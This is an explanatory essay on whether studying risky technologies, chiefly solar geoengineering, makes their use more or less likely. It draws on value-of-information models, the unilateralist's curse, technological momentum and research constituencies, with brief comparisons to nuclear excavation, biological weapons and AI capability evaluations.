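# Whether studying a risky technology tends to deter or enable its use

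## The question and the terms it needs

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes study a technology that many people hope nobody will ever use. Their work may reveal dangers that deter decision-makers from using it. It may also leave behind equipment, trained people and committed backers that make the technology easier to use. People have long disagreed about which outcome is more likely, and they have debated the question at length over proposals to cool the Earth deliberately.

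Those proposals are called solar radiation modification (SRM), or solar geoengineering. They would reflect a little more sunlight back to space so that the planet warms less. In the most-studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release a gas such as sulphur dioxide at high altitude, where it would form tiny reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C the following year. SRM would only mask warming, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), because it does nothing about the greenhouse gases that cause it.

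In 2021 a Harvard team hoped to fly a balloon over northern Sweden for SCoPEx, an experiment that would release a tiny quantity of reflective particles and measure what they did. Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and the flight did not go ahead. Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, and Andy Parker, a specialist in solar geoengineering policy, thought the objectors had made the world less safe. That summer, writing in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argued in an essay called "Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard" that experiments expose bad ideas while there is still time to drop them, and that leaders who know little about a technology's faults might use it in a panic.

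Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, takes the opposite view. When a British government agency announced £57 million in 2025 for research on climate cooling, Hulme wrote, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ARIA's announcement on research projects*, that the government was leading the world down "the slippery slope" to dangerous large-scale use. A slippery-slope argument holds that research should not start because it will lead, step by step, to use that people should avoid. Hulme also argued that no model or small test can show that SRM is safe, because only full-scale operation could show that. If so, small tests make large-scale use more feasible without ever justifying it. Bodansky and Parker could reply that a small test can still show that a technology is useless or harmful, which is enough for their purpose.

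SCoPEx fits both descriptions. Bodansky and Parker listed two questions for it, whether the particles would reflect sunlight usefully and whether they would damage the ozone layer. Evidence of ozone damage could stop work on the technology, but an engineer would need evidence of useful reflection to develop it. The Saami Council, which speaks for the Indigenous Saami people, saw the project as development. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* refers to a technology that the project "seeks to develop".

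### Four products of research

The word "research" hides at least four products, and they push the chance of use in different directions.

The argument that research deters use depends on research revealing risks or showing that the technology does not work. Much about SRM is still unknown. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) reports that, for the same amount of injected sulphur, some climate models predict about twice as much cooling as others. But learning more deters use only if the findings are unfavourable. A more certain estimate of cooling per tonne would also help an operator work out how much to spray.

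Practical ability means hardware, materials, procedures and people who know how to use them. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Gruener's organisation, Reflective, sets out 45 research activities that cover both products. They include studies of monsoons, crop yields and ice sheets, as well as work on sulphur dioxide hardware, aircraft modification and sulphur supply chains.

A research constituency consists of the people and organisations whose jobs, money or standing depend on a line of research continuing or being applied. In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), the philosopher Dale Jamieson warned that a research programme often creates a community that acts as an interest group for the technology, and whose members are also the experts decision-makers consult. *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, extends this concern to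 institutions, arguing that a body that studies only geoengineering loses its reason to exist if geoengineering is no longer a serious option. The article proposes giving such a body many climate strategies to compare and rewarding its scientists for exposing the bad ones.

SRM now has the beginnings of a constituency. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on deliberate climate intervention. They remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, so it would be wrong to treat them as a lobby for use. Scientists whose salaries depend on SRM research have a motive to keep the question of its use open, but that doesn't mean they want it used. Many SRM researchers say they hope nobody ever has to deploy it.

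Public acceptance is the least predictable of the four. Familiarity may make a strange idea seem normal, or it may alarm people who had never thought about it. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, from a group that publishes information on SRM, reports that some governance experts think opposition to small experiments comes from the "symbolic act of going outside," which makes SRM feel real, rather than from the experiments' physical effects. In 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, and the city council soon voted to stop it.

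One programme can yield all four products. An example is nuclear excavation, the use of buried nuclear explosions to dig canals, harbours or cuttings, which both the United States and the Soviet Union tried. The American programme, Plowshare, ran from 1957 to 1977, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* describes its outputs. Engineers gained test data and experience with the explosives. A natural gas company and a federal bureau joined one of the experiments as partners. More than 400 observers from the press, the public and foreign nations attended a test in 1961. The laboratory also set up a biomedical programme to study fallout, the risk that critics of the explosions had in mind.

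Whether research deters or enables the use of a risky technology depends on the kind and amount of research.

### Which kinds of research create the most ability

Of the four products, practical ability is the easiest to rank in advance. The order below runs from least to most.

| Kind of research | What it leaves behind | Example from SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Desk study | Arguments, estimates, lists of unknowns | Reflective's planned analysis of sulphur supply chains |
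| Computer model | Predicted effects, candidate doses and locations | A comparison of climate models, under way since 2011, that Poulin describes |
| Laboratory work | Tested materials, handling skills | Chamber studies of particles in Reflective's plan |
| Field test | Working instruments, crews, experience with permits | The release of about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide that Gruener proposes |
| Prototype | A working version of the delivery system | A balloon and kilometre-long hose, cancelled in 2012, in SRM360's account |

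This is a rule of thumb with important exceptions, because what a team is trying to find out can matter more than where it works or how much it releases. The supply-chain analysis needs no apparatus, yet its subject is how to obtain the material. One of the British projects plans to send mineral dust to the stratosphere in a box and bring it back without releasing any, which is a field test but creates very little ability to cool anything. The cancelled hose test would have sprayed only harmless water, but it would have been practice for delivery.

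Size is an especially poor guide. In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) identified 14 plausible outdoor experiments across three approaches and concluded that they do not divide well into "small-scale" and "large-scale". They instead sorted the experiments by feasibility and by the rules that would apply to each. Teams could carry out the experiments in the middle group with existing techniques, but these experiments would probably cross regulatory thresholds, and governance for them is underdeveloped.

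Most SRM research so far has used computer models and laboratories. These probably can't supply all the useful knowledge, which makes the choice harder. Reflective estimates that its first outdoor phase, costing $70 million to $150 million, would cut uncertainty about cooling per tonne by about 25%. It expects a second phase with larger releases, costing $270 million to $1.14 billion, to bring the total reduction to about two-thirds. Reflective wants this work done, so its forecasts deserve some scepticism. But it is plausible that the steps that teach the most about this uncertainty also do the most to build the ability to use SRM, and that they employ more people.

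Research planners therefore put checkpoints between the steps. Gruener proposes gates at which independent judges would compare the evidence with criteria set in advance, then repeat the work, stop it or let it continue. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency behind the 2025 funding, pays for outdoor experiments only where models and indoor work cannot answer the question, according to Symes (2026) in *Exploring Climate Cooling*. Still, ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* gives the programme's aim as finding out whether cooling methods could be "feasible, scalable, and safe", and the first two terms concern the ability to use these methods.

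### Use, and what would have happened anyway

"Use" means operating the technology for its real purpose, rather than laboratory work, modelling or a field test. The purpose of SRM is cooling, and the purpose of nuclear excavation is to create a canal or harbour that ships can enter.

The boundary between research and use depends more on purpose than on quantity. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons of sulphur dioxide to back them. The balloons had released about 0.1 tons, according to the company's 2025 disclosure to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Poulin cites. Gruener's first outdoor experiments would release around a hundred times as much, yet they would be research, while the balloons are an attempt at use, though far too small to affect the climate. Gruener's plan ends with "monitored cooling", a slow ramp-up that operators could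 pause or reverse. The plan lists this as Phase 3 of a research roadmap, but it is use, because its purpose would be to cool the planet. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, treats this blurring of research and deployment as typical of geoengineering. Lawmakers still lack clear legal definitions of either.

Two more terms describe what research does to the chance of use. The deterring effect is the amount by which research lowers that chance, compared with no research. The enabling effect is the amount by which research raises it. ("Deter" in this sense has nothing to do with military deterrence.) Both can be at work in one project, so:

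chance of use with research = chance without research + enabling effect − deterring effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 20% chance of being used if nobody studies it. A research programme builds equipment that raises the chance by 10 percentage points and uncovers hazards that lower it by 15. The chance falls to 15%, so on balance the research has deterred use. Now suppose the starting chance was only 2%, and the equipment again adds 10 points. Even if the hazards were serious enough to rule out use altogether, the research would lower the chance by only 2 points overall, because use was already unlikely.

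The starting chance is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. A technology that was cancelled might have failed anyway, and one that was deployed might have been used even without the research, perhaps sooner and with less care. If one government declines to fund the research, a company or a rival state may still do it.

British policy on SRM shows why the question needs a counterfactual. After a Royal Society report in 2009, the government paid for three SRM projects. They ended in 2014, and in 2021 Bodansky and Parker took the lack of any renewal as evidence that there was no slippery slope. Then in 2025 ARIA awarded £56.8 million to 22 projects on climate cooling. Hulme might say that this shows there was a slope. But the second programme supports that view only if the first helped to bring it about, and continued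 warming is an obvious alternative explanation. Mark Symes, who directs the ARIA programme, justifies it by the "at least 2.8 degrees" of warming that current policies imply. Even if the first programme did lead to the second, more research is not yet use. Bodansky and Parker admitted a similar gap in their own argument, since they could not say how deeply Britain would have cut its emissions if its ministers had never heard of SRM.

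These terms apply differently to two other technologies. The first is biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. A 1972 international convention bans developing and stockpiling them but permits protective work, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from weapons development. Because attacks are rare, there is more historical evidence about whether states went on to build and stockpile these weapons than about whether they were used.

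A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would allow serious harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. Some developers have tied these tests to capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Unlike in the other cases, the ability usually exists before testing, because the developer's training produced it. "Use" here can mean the developer releasing the model or someone later doing harm with it, and a test bears most directly on the release.

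### Whether less use is better

Nothing so far implies that use is bad, which is a separate question from whether research leads to use. In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies argues that the slippery-slope argument against SRM research needs both a likelihood premise, that research will lead to use, and a desirability premise, that there are decisive moral reasons against use. Serious reasons aren't enough, in Callies's view, because people often face choices with serious reasons on both sides.

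Callies doubts both premises. Against the first, he points out that only about one in nine pharmaceutical compounds gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. These examples refute the claim that research inevitably leads to use, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that research makes use more likely. Compounds that nobody studies reach development at a much lower rate, and South Africa could not have considered using a bomb it had never built.

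Even Jamieson, who was worried, did not rule out that SRM could be desirable. In 1996 he thought that nobody should yet try to engineer the climate, but he gave research lukewarm support because SRM might one day be the lesser of two evils. Bodansky and Parker likewise allow that research could find SRM feasible and safe. If it did, enabling its use would be beneficial, and a false alarm that scared governments away would be harmful. Gruener accepts that SRM may instead turn out to be a bad idea, in which case the research plan "will have done its job".

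The balance of benefit and harm differs by technology. Hardly anyone would consider a biological weapons attack a good outcome. A canal is useful, but people object to using nuclear explosives to dig it. An AI model that can find security flaws may help both defenders and attackers. The merits of SRM are disputed because it might cool the planet within a few years, but rapid warming would follow if operators stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high. If research were shown to make SRM more likely, Hulme would have reason for alarm, but someone else might welcome it. The value of the research also depends on whether its findings could change anyone's decision.

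## When findings change the decision: a worked model

A family that will buy a house whatever the surveyor reports gains nothing by paying for a survey. If a bad report would make them decide not to buy, the survey's worth depends on how likely a bad report is and how much it would save them. Decision theorists call this worth the value of information, meaning how much the expected outcome of a decision improves when the decider learns something first. The expected outcome, or expected value, is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

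### One study, two starting points

Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial and a 40% chance of being harmful. Using it has a value of −100 if it is harmful, and not using it has a value of 0. A government can commission a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. These numbers are illustrative.

In case A, using a beneficial technology is worth 50. Without the study, the expected value of use is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so the government declines and gets 0. With the study, it uses the technology only after a favourable result, which has a probability of 0.56. This is the sum of a 0.48 chance that the technology is beneficial and the study confirms it, and a 0.08 chance that the technology is harmful and the study misses the harm. The expected value is now 0.48 × 50 − 0.08 × 100 = 16. Using the technology after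 an unfavourable result would add 0.12 × 50 − 0.32 × 100 = −26, so the government declines then too.

In case B, using a beneficial technology is worth 80 and everything else stays the same. The expected value of use without a study is 8, so the government goes ahead despite a 40% chance of harm. With the study, it again goes ahead only if the result is favourable.

| | Chance of use | Chance of harmful use | Expected value |
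|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, no study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case A, with study | 0.56 | 0.08 | 16 |
| Case B, no study | 1 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Case B, with study | 0.56 | 0.08 | 30.4 |

The same study enables use in case A and deters it in case B because, without the study, the government would not use the technology in A but would use it in B. This default switches when the benefit passes about 67, so a modest disagreement about how useful a technology would be can lead two people to opposite conclusions about whether studying it makes use more likely. The study raises the expected value in both cases, even though it introduces a risk of harmful use in case A.

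A study is worthless if it is too inaccurate to change what the government does. In case A, a favourable result justifies use only if the study is right more than 57% of the time. In case B, an unfavourable result justifies stopping only if the study is right more than 55% of the time.

Hulme's complaint that small tests cannot show whether SRM is safe is a version of this problem. A research fellow at Lancaster University made a similar complaint against Bodansky and Parker in *Solar Climate Intervention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni agree that small experiments can't resolve most large-scale uncertainties, but they defend some experiments because data on how particles form and grow would improve the climate models that scientists use for the larger questions. Moderate-scale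 deployment may not help either. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) present a model in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* in which small and medium deployments slow down learning, and only an unrealistically large one speeds it up.

### An outsider who ignores the findings

Research can enable others to use a technology as well as inform the government. Suppose a study enables an outsider, perhaps another state or a company, to use the technology, and the outsider does so with probability q whatever the findings. After a favourable result this makes no difference, because the government was going to use the technology anyway. After an unfavourable one, the outsider's use brings back the −26 that the government had avoided. The expected value in case A becomes 16 − 26q, which reaches zero when q is about 0.62. If q is higher than that, the government would do better not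 to commission the study.

The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned about this sort of outsider in a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, which O'Loughlin and Visioni quote. They said that even small trials could develop a technology for somebody else to use, and gave "Musk, Trump or Putin" as examples.

The break-even q of 0.62 is based on the assumption that the outsider could not act without the research. If the outsider already had a 30% chance of acting, declining the study in case A would have an expected value of −3 instead of 0, and the break-even q would rise to about 0.73. If the research made no difference to the outsider's chances, the study would be worth having at any q below 1. In case B, the outsider can cancel the gain from the study but can't make the outcome worse than it would have been without the study, because the government would have used the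 technology anyway.

Other countries might also hold the outsider back. Scott Barrett of Columbia University, in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018), expects them to respond to an attempt at SRM by offering help with adapting to climate change, or by threatening trade sanctions or even a military strike. In the same volume, Daniel Heyen of ETH Zurich describes a different danger, an outsider who does read the findings. The country that most wants cooling may hold back while it is unsure how SRM's side effects would affect its own territory, and research could remove that doubt. It could also show which countries would become wetter and which drier, and countries that know they will gain have less reason to bargain with those that will lose.

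### When more information can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under ordinary conditions, free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected value. The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2020), in *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies*, uses the theorem to ask what could make SRM research a bad idea. Gathering the information could have side effects, such as prompting somebody else to act, or the people who later use the findings could misread them.

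Biased research is an example of the second problem. If the study in case A wrongly cleared a harmful technology 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the government still trusted it, the expected value would fall from 16 to 0. Winsberg thinks that biased research and a rogue nation are the two main dangers of stratospheric aerosol injection, and that public support for research would reduce both dangers more than it would worsen them. This is a judgement about institutions that doesn't follow from Good's theorem.

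Milana Kostic points out in a 2023 reply to Winsberg that the theorem sometimes fails for people who are especially averse to risk. In Case A, a cautious government could value its options by starting from the worst outcome and weighting each improvement on it by the square of its probability. Under this simple rule, it would use the technology after a favourable result. But before the study, it would value the plan to do the study and act on the result at about −4, because the plan introduces an 8% chance of disaster. It would therefore prefer not to do the study. This exception may describe some opponents of SRM research, since many of them reason in a precautionary way.

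The worked example also leaves out the cost of research, treats use as all or nothing, and has one government decide once. *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) instead divides that decision among three generations. The first chooses whether to study SRM. The second chooses how far to cut emissions, and can study SRM itself if the first did not. The third finds out whether climate damage is severe and, if it is, decides whether to use SRM.

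In this model, research by the first generation makes use more likely, which Quaas and colleagues treat as a formal version of the slippery slope. A second generation that knows SRM is safe cuts emissions less, so the third is more likely to face severe damage that would warrant SRM. But in their main case the second generation would do cheap research even if the first had not, so the result compares learning early with learning a generation later.

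Quaas and colleagues do not think this slope is a reason to avoid research. In their model, the first generation would turn down free research only if it cared more about the third generation, relative to the second, than the second generation will, and if the extra emissions cuts prompted by bad news about SRM were too small to offset the cuts lost after good news. The first condition arises whenever a society averages the preferences of citizens who discount the future at different rates.

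### What the information might be worth for SRM

*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates that value in dollars. It extends DICE, a widely used model that links the world economy to a simplified climate, and has a single planner make every decision to maximise global welfare. The planner does not know how evenly SRM would offset the regional effects of greenhouse gases, and considers five possibilities, in which SRM could cut global climate damage by 45% to 99%. The model sets the cost of deployment and direct harms, such as ozone loss, at 0.1% of world output for each watt per square metre of warming that SRM offsets. It discounts future consumption at 3% a year.

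Removing all the uncertainty in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion to this planner, and reducing it by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion. Harding and colleagues put the cost of a large research programme at around $2 billion. They warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but such an error would hardly matter because the benefits are so much larger than the cost.

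They also estimated the cost of being wrong. A planner who always believes that SRM works perfectly, when its effectiveness is near the bottom of the range, loses about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake costs about $95 trillion. If the planner is instead uncertain but overconfident until 2050, then learns the truth, the overconfidence costs at most $1.9 trillion, whereas a moratorium on SRM until 2050 costs about $10 trillion.

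These results depend heavily on the default. SRM reduces total climate damage in all five possibilities, so the planner always uses it, and learning changes only how much. None of the five matches the 40% chance of harm in the worked example. A moratorium is bound to look expensive when the technology is certain to help. Harding and colleagues regard their range as pessimistic compared with what climate models predict, and that is a fair defence of the physics. But their planner faces no rivals, and they concede that with many governments, better information could reduce welfare or make it easier for one country to act alone. Their $4.5 trillion figure is best read as what a benevolent world government ought to pay for the research.

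### The unilateralist's curse

A careful, well-meaning outsider can still act against the evidence. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who can each act alone and want only the common good. Each agent's estimate of the value of acting equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any agent whose estimate is positive acts.

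If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F(−V) is the chance that a single agent's error is too small to make the action look good. When V is −1, a single agent acts by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty, the number of nations in Bostrom and colleagues' geoengineering example. The chance grows because the action happens if even the most optimistic agent favors it, and the highest estimate in a group tends to rise with the number of agents.

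Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should compensate by holding back, for instance by deferring to a majority vote or requiring a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around zero, with the same standard deviation as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. They admit that history offers some evidence against their principle, since dissidents who ignored their peers have often done good. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a project, so research that needs everyone's consent will probably be stopped too often.

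Research can both increase the number of agents able to act and reduce the errors in their estimates. Suppose research on an option worth −1 halves the typical error but raises the number of capable nations from four to twenty. By the same formula, the chance of a mistaken launch falls from 50% to 37%. With forty capable nations, the chance would instead rise to 60%, and with about thirty it would stay at 50%. Published findings would also make the errors less independent, since all the nations would be working from the same data. That should mean fewer lone misjudgements, but a flaw in the data could mislead every nation at once.

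### Whether ignorance invites use in a panic

Bodansky and Parker's argument for SRM research, in Issues in Science and Technology, depends on what governments would do in an emergency. Without safe experiments, they write, the world faces "a cliff edge, from which panicked states might take a leap of faith". They suggest this could have happened with ocean iron fertilisation, a proposal to remove carbon dioxide by feeding algae, if nobody had tested it at sea. They think even research that only uncovered more uncertainty would help, because it would stop leaders from mistaking SRM for an easy fix. David Keith, one of the three researchers behind the dollar estimates, made a similar case in Project Syndicate in 2019. He thought a climate catastrophe before mid-century could plausibly prompt some governments to consider SRM, and that avoiding research now might make misuse more likely.

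The worked example can represent such a crisis by raising the benefit of a technology that works, since doing nothing has become more dangerous. If the benefit rises from 50 to 80, case A becomes case B, and a government that would have declined the technology now uses it untested. An earlier study would have cut the chance of harmful use from 40% to 8%. So the argument works if a crisis makes using the technology the default.

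However, the government must decide on the study before it knows whether a crisis will come. If the probability of a crisis is c, then without the study the chance of use is c and the chance of harmful use is 0.4c. With the study, the government uses the technology if the result is favourable, whether or not there is a crisis, so the chance of use is 56% and the chance of harmful use is 8%. The study therefore reduces harmful use if c is above 20%, but reduces use overall only if c is above 56%. If c is between 20% and 56%, Hulme and Bodansky and Parker would both be right, because research would make use more likely, as Hulme argues, and disastrous use less likely, as Bodansky and Parker argue.

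It is uncertain whether a crisis would change the default. Barrett thinks some countries may eventually feel they have little choice but to use SRM. But in the model by Quaas and colleagues, an uninformed generation facing severe damage weighs that known damage against the uncertain effects of untested SRM, and may well decide not to use it. Bodansky and Parker give no example of a government that used an untested climate technology in a panic.

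Their argument also works only if leaders are frightened enough to use SRM without evidence but calm enough to follow a study that advises against it. If panicked leaders would ignore that advice, the study gives no protection in the situation it was meant for. A government also can't use SRM without aircraft, material and crews. If those take years to assemble, a country that has never worked on SRM may be unable to act while the panic lasts. The danger of panic is therefore a better reason to study SRM's hazards than to build the equipment for delivering it.

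## How research can lead towards use: the proposed mechanisms

In the worked example, a government is free to follow whatever a study finds. In practice, a research programme may change what the government can easily abandon, whom it listens to and what it regards as normal. Historians, economists and philosophers have proposed several such mechanisms. Some come from the study of technologies already in use, so they may be weaker when a technology is still only being researched.

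### Momentum in the German petrol works

Technological momentum is the tendency of a technical system to become harder to stop as money, skills and institutions gather around it. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 essay on German industry's use of hydrogenation, the reaction of a substance with hydrogen. The Swedish study *Syntetisk bensin* notes that Hughes started from the Nuremberg trial of representatives of I.G. Farben, a German chemical conglomerate.

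BASF, one of the firms that later formed I.G. Farben, began making ammonia at high pressure in 1913 and methanol in 1923, according to its *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*. The ammonia went into fertiliser and, during the First World War, explosives. After the war, the firm had large plants and many experts in high-pressure chemistry, and Hughes argued that these experts looked for new uses for the plants and their skills. One was making petrol from coal. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented the idea in 1913, and BASF's Matthias Pier made it work on an industrial scale. The first tank car of coal-based petrol left the firm's Leuna works in 1927.

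Then oil prices fell, and the synthetic petrol could not compete. I.G. Farben had invested too much in the process to give it up easily, and in December 1933 the new Nazi government guaranteed the company a price and a market. According to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*, the coal hydrogenation plants kept Germany fighting during the Second World War.

Hughes's case shows how each commitment made the next one more attractive, but it is less convincing about what would have happened otherwise. A government preparing for war with little oil of its own had an obvious reason to buy synthetic petrol, and German chemists had a second process for making it from coal. Momentum may have influenced which firm supplied the fuel, and how soon, more than whether Germany made it. The momentum also came from factories that had been selling ammonia for years, and a few grants for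 computer modelling would create much less.

According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes thought momentum could be resisted, and pointed to Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils delayed electrification for years. But outsiders tend to lose influence as a system grows. Hughes's theory, as Shields (2007) explains it in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, is that a system gradually absorbs the parts of its surroundings that make its future uncertain. Shields finds this in American car transport, which was open to outside influence in about 1895 and largely closed to it by 1940. I.G. Farben's price guarantee likewise made its market less uncertain.

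### Early ignorance and later lock-in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem this creates for governments, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change or stop it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to see why they should. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

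Research can ease the dilemma or make it worse. A study of ozone loss provides knowledge while stopping is still easy, whereas building a fleet of aircraft makes stopping harder sooner. Collingridge advised choosing options whose mistakes are easy to detect and correct. By that standard, SRM research does much better than SRM itself, because a government can cancel a modelling project with little disruption, while a sudden end to large-scale cooling would bring rapid warming.

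Lock-in occurs when a technology is so entrenched that even a better rival can't displace it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how rising returns can cause this, with a technology becoming more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half of them value A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more than A. Each earlier sale of a technology adds 1 point to its value for everyone, perhaps because its makers have improved it. At first, buyers follow their own tastes. But the order in which they arrive can, by chance alone, put A more than 10 sales ahead. From then on, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and B never recovers.

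Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) extend this work in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*. They argue that a technology can break out of lock-in only if a third force, besides the market and the technology itself, disrupts it, and that this force might be legislation.

Nobody has yet adopted SRM on a scale that could produce this kind of lock-in, but something similar could happen within the research. Sulphur is the best-studied material for SRM, and each new study makes it more convenient to study further, even if another material would do less damage.

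Past spending can also keep a project going, and this isn't always irrational. Suppose a delivery system would cost $10 billion and bring benefits worth $6 billion, so a sensible government would refuse to build it. If a research programme has already paid for half the work, finishing costs only $5 billion and brings the full $6 billion, so the same government should go ahead. Sunk-cost bias would make it finish even when the remaining cost exceeds the benefits. If it had spent only $2 billion, for example, it would pay another $8 billion for the same benefits rather than admit that the first $2 billion was wasted. Better accounting can correct this bias, but it can't remove the rational reason to continue, which depends on whether the research pays for expensive parts of the delivery system.

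### Tang's five slippery slopes

Writers who warn that SRM research is a slippery slope often mean different causes. *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang, 2023) sorts these causes into five pathways, each a feedback loop in which early research sets off changes that encourage further steps. Tang accepts that the loops may currently seem unlikely, but thinks the future is too uncertain to dismiss them. Knowing what drives each loop can help people recognise its signs and find ways to interrupt it.

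In one pathway, research improves the technology's performance for its price, and sunk-cost bias makes people reluctant to abandon it. Signs of this would be falling estimates of the cost per degree of cooling, and budget requests that cite past spending as a reason to continue. A government could counter the bias by giving the decision to people who did not approve the earlier spending and telling them to count only future costs and benefits. To slow the fall in costs, it would have to hold back the engineering work.

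Normalisation and legitimisation are harder to measure. Research can make an option respectable, so that officials begin to list it beside ordinary policies. Möller's *The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering* describes how a scientific community helped turn a thought experiment once taboo among scientists into a subject of global climate politics. One possible sign is the number of official documents that discuss the option. *Confronting the Crisis* found 2 US policy documents on climate engineering in 2008 and 12 in 2009, then 8 in 2018 and 29 in 2019. Research funding also grew. But a document can mention an idea to reject it, and politicians' interest may have led to the funding rather than the other way round. A better sign would be a change in what the documents recommend. Open public debate could interrupt this pathway, as could a clear statement from a funder that paying for research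 does not mean endorsing use.

Research can also change who has power by giving some people money, expertise and access to ministers, which they can use to win more of all three. One sign of this would be the same people proposing a programme, carrying it out and advising the government on whether to extend it. Independent advisers would weaken this feedback loop if they knew enough to disagree with the specialists.

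Hype begins with a promise that attracts money and talent, which make the promise more believable. Its signs would be claims that grow faster than results and deadlines that keep being pushed back. Published milestones and negative results can counter it. Hype can also deter use, because investors and officials who feel misled may abandon the technology.

Tang's last pathway is incremental development, in which each step is only slightly larger than the one before. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* compiled proposed releases of material and found a gap of seven orders of magnitude between the largest proposed experiment and plans for early deployment. A programme could cross that gap in seven tenfold steps without any one of them looking like the start of use. The sign of this happening would be proposals that justify each release by comparing it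 with the previous one, rather than by naming a question that only a larger release could answer. Exit ramps, which resemble the gates in Gruener's plan, could interrupt this pathway. The size of the gap suggests that SRM is still at an early stage of it.

Tang treats a slippery slope as a process and lock-in as a state it may lead to. This distinction allows Tang to make the unexpected recommendation that people encourage lock-in, at least in the short term, because it is better than an unchecked feedback loop. The idea makes most sense if people choose what to lock in. A treaty that fixed strict limits on testing, for example, would also be hard to reverse.

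### How a research constituency forms and acts

A research constituency can form without anyone intending it. Suppose a ministry gives a university a five-year grant to study a new way of cooling the planet. The university hires young scientists, who spend those years learning skills that few other employers want. When the grant is about to end, they apply for another and can honestly say that important questions remain. A national laboratory whose original mission is shrinking offers its staff and equipment. A start-up raises money from investors, who will get it back only if somebody buys the product. The official who runs the programme defends its budget, because ministries tend to cut undefended ones.

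These people want different things. The scientists need the research to continue, and an unanswered question helps with that more than a decision to go ahead. The official may be content with another phase of study. Only the firm and its investors depend on use. A constituency of grant-holders might therefore prolong research for decades without bringing use much closer, while one that includes contractors has a stronger reason to press for use.

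Jane Long and Dane Scott, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, give an example of contractors who did this. California used to require the excavation of soil contaminated by leaking petrol tanks. When researchers showed that bacteria in the soil would eventually consume the petrol, companies that made money from excavation fought a change in the rules. This is good evidence that firms defend their income against unwelcome findings, but these firms were defending a method already in use, not promoting one still under study.

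Long and Scott also discuss the British balloon-and-hose project that ended in 2012. Public discussion revealed that one of its investigators had intellectual property interests in the balloon technology, and the investigators then stopped the test themselves. A financial interest had formed before any launch, but it wasn't strong enough to keep the test going once it became public.

Such interests are harder to expose if scientists hide the purpose of their work. Long and Scott say some researchers play down the relevance of their cloud studies to geoengineering because the subject is controversial. They recommend that scientists state their purpose openly and that publicly funded research not lead to patents. They also suggest borrowing a method from nuclear weapons laboratories, where secrecy limited ordinary peer review. One team developed an idea while a rival "red team" looked for everything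 wrong with it. Members of a red team also have jobs and reputations at stake, but they earn them by finding faults. Research on hazards can similarly create a group of people with a stake in caution.

### Skills that fade when work stops

Ending research can erode existing ability as well as prevent new ability from developing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented". They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who stressed the judgement needed to decide how far to trust a computer's prediction about a new design. The designers had developed this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down.

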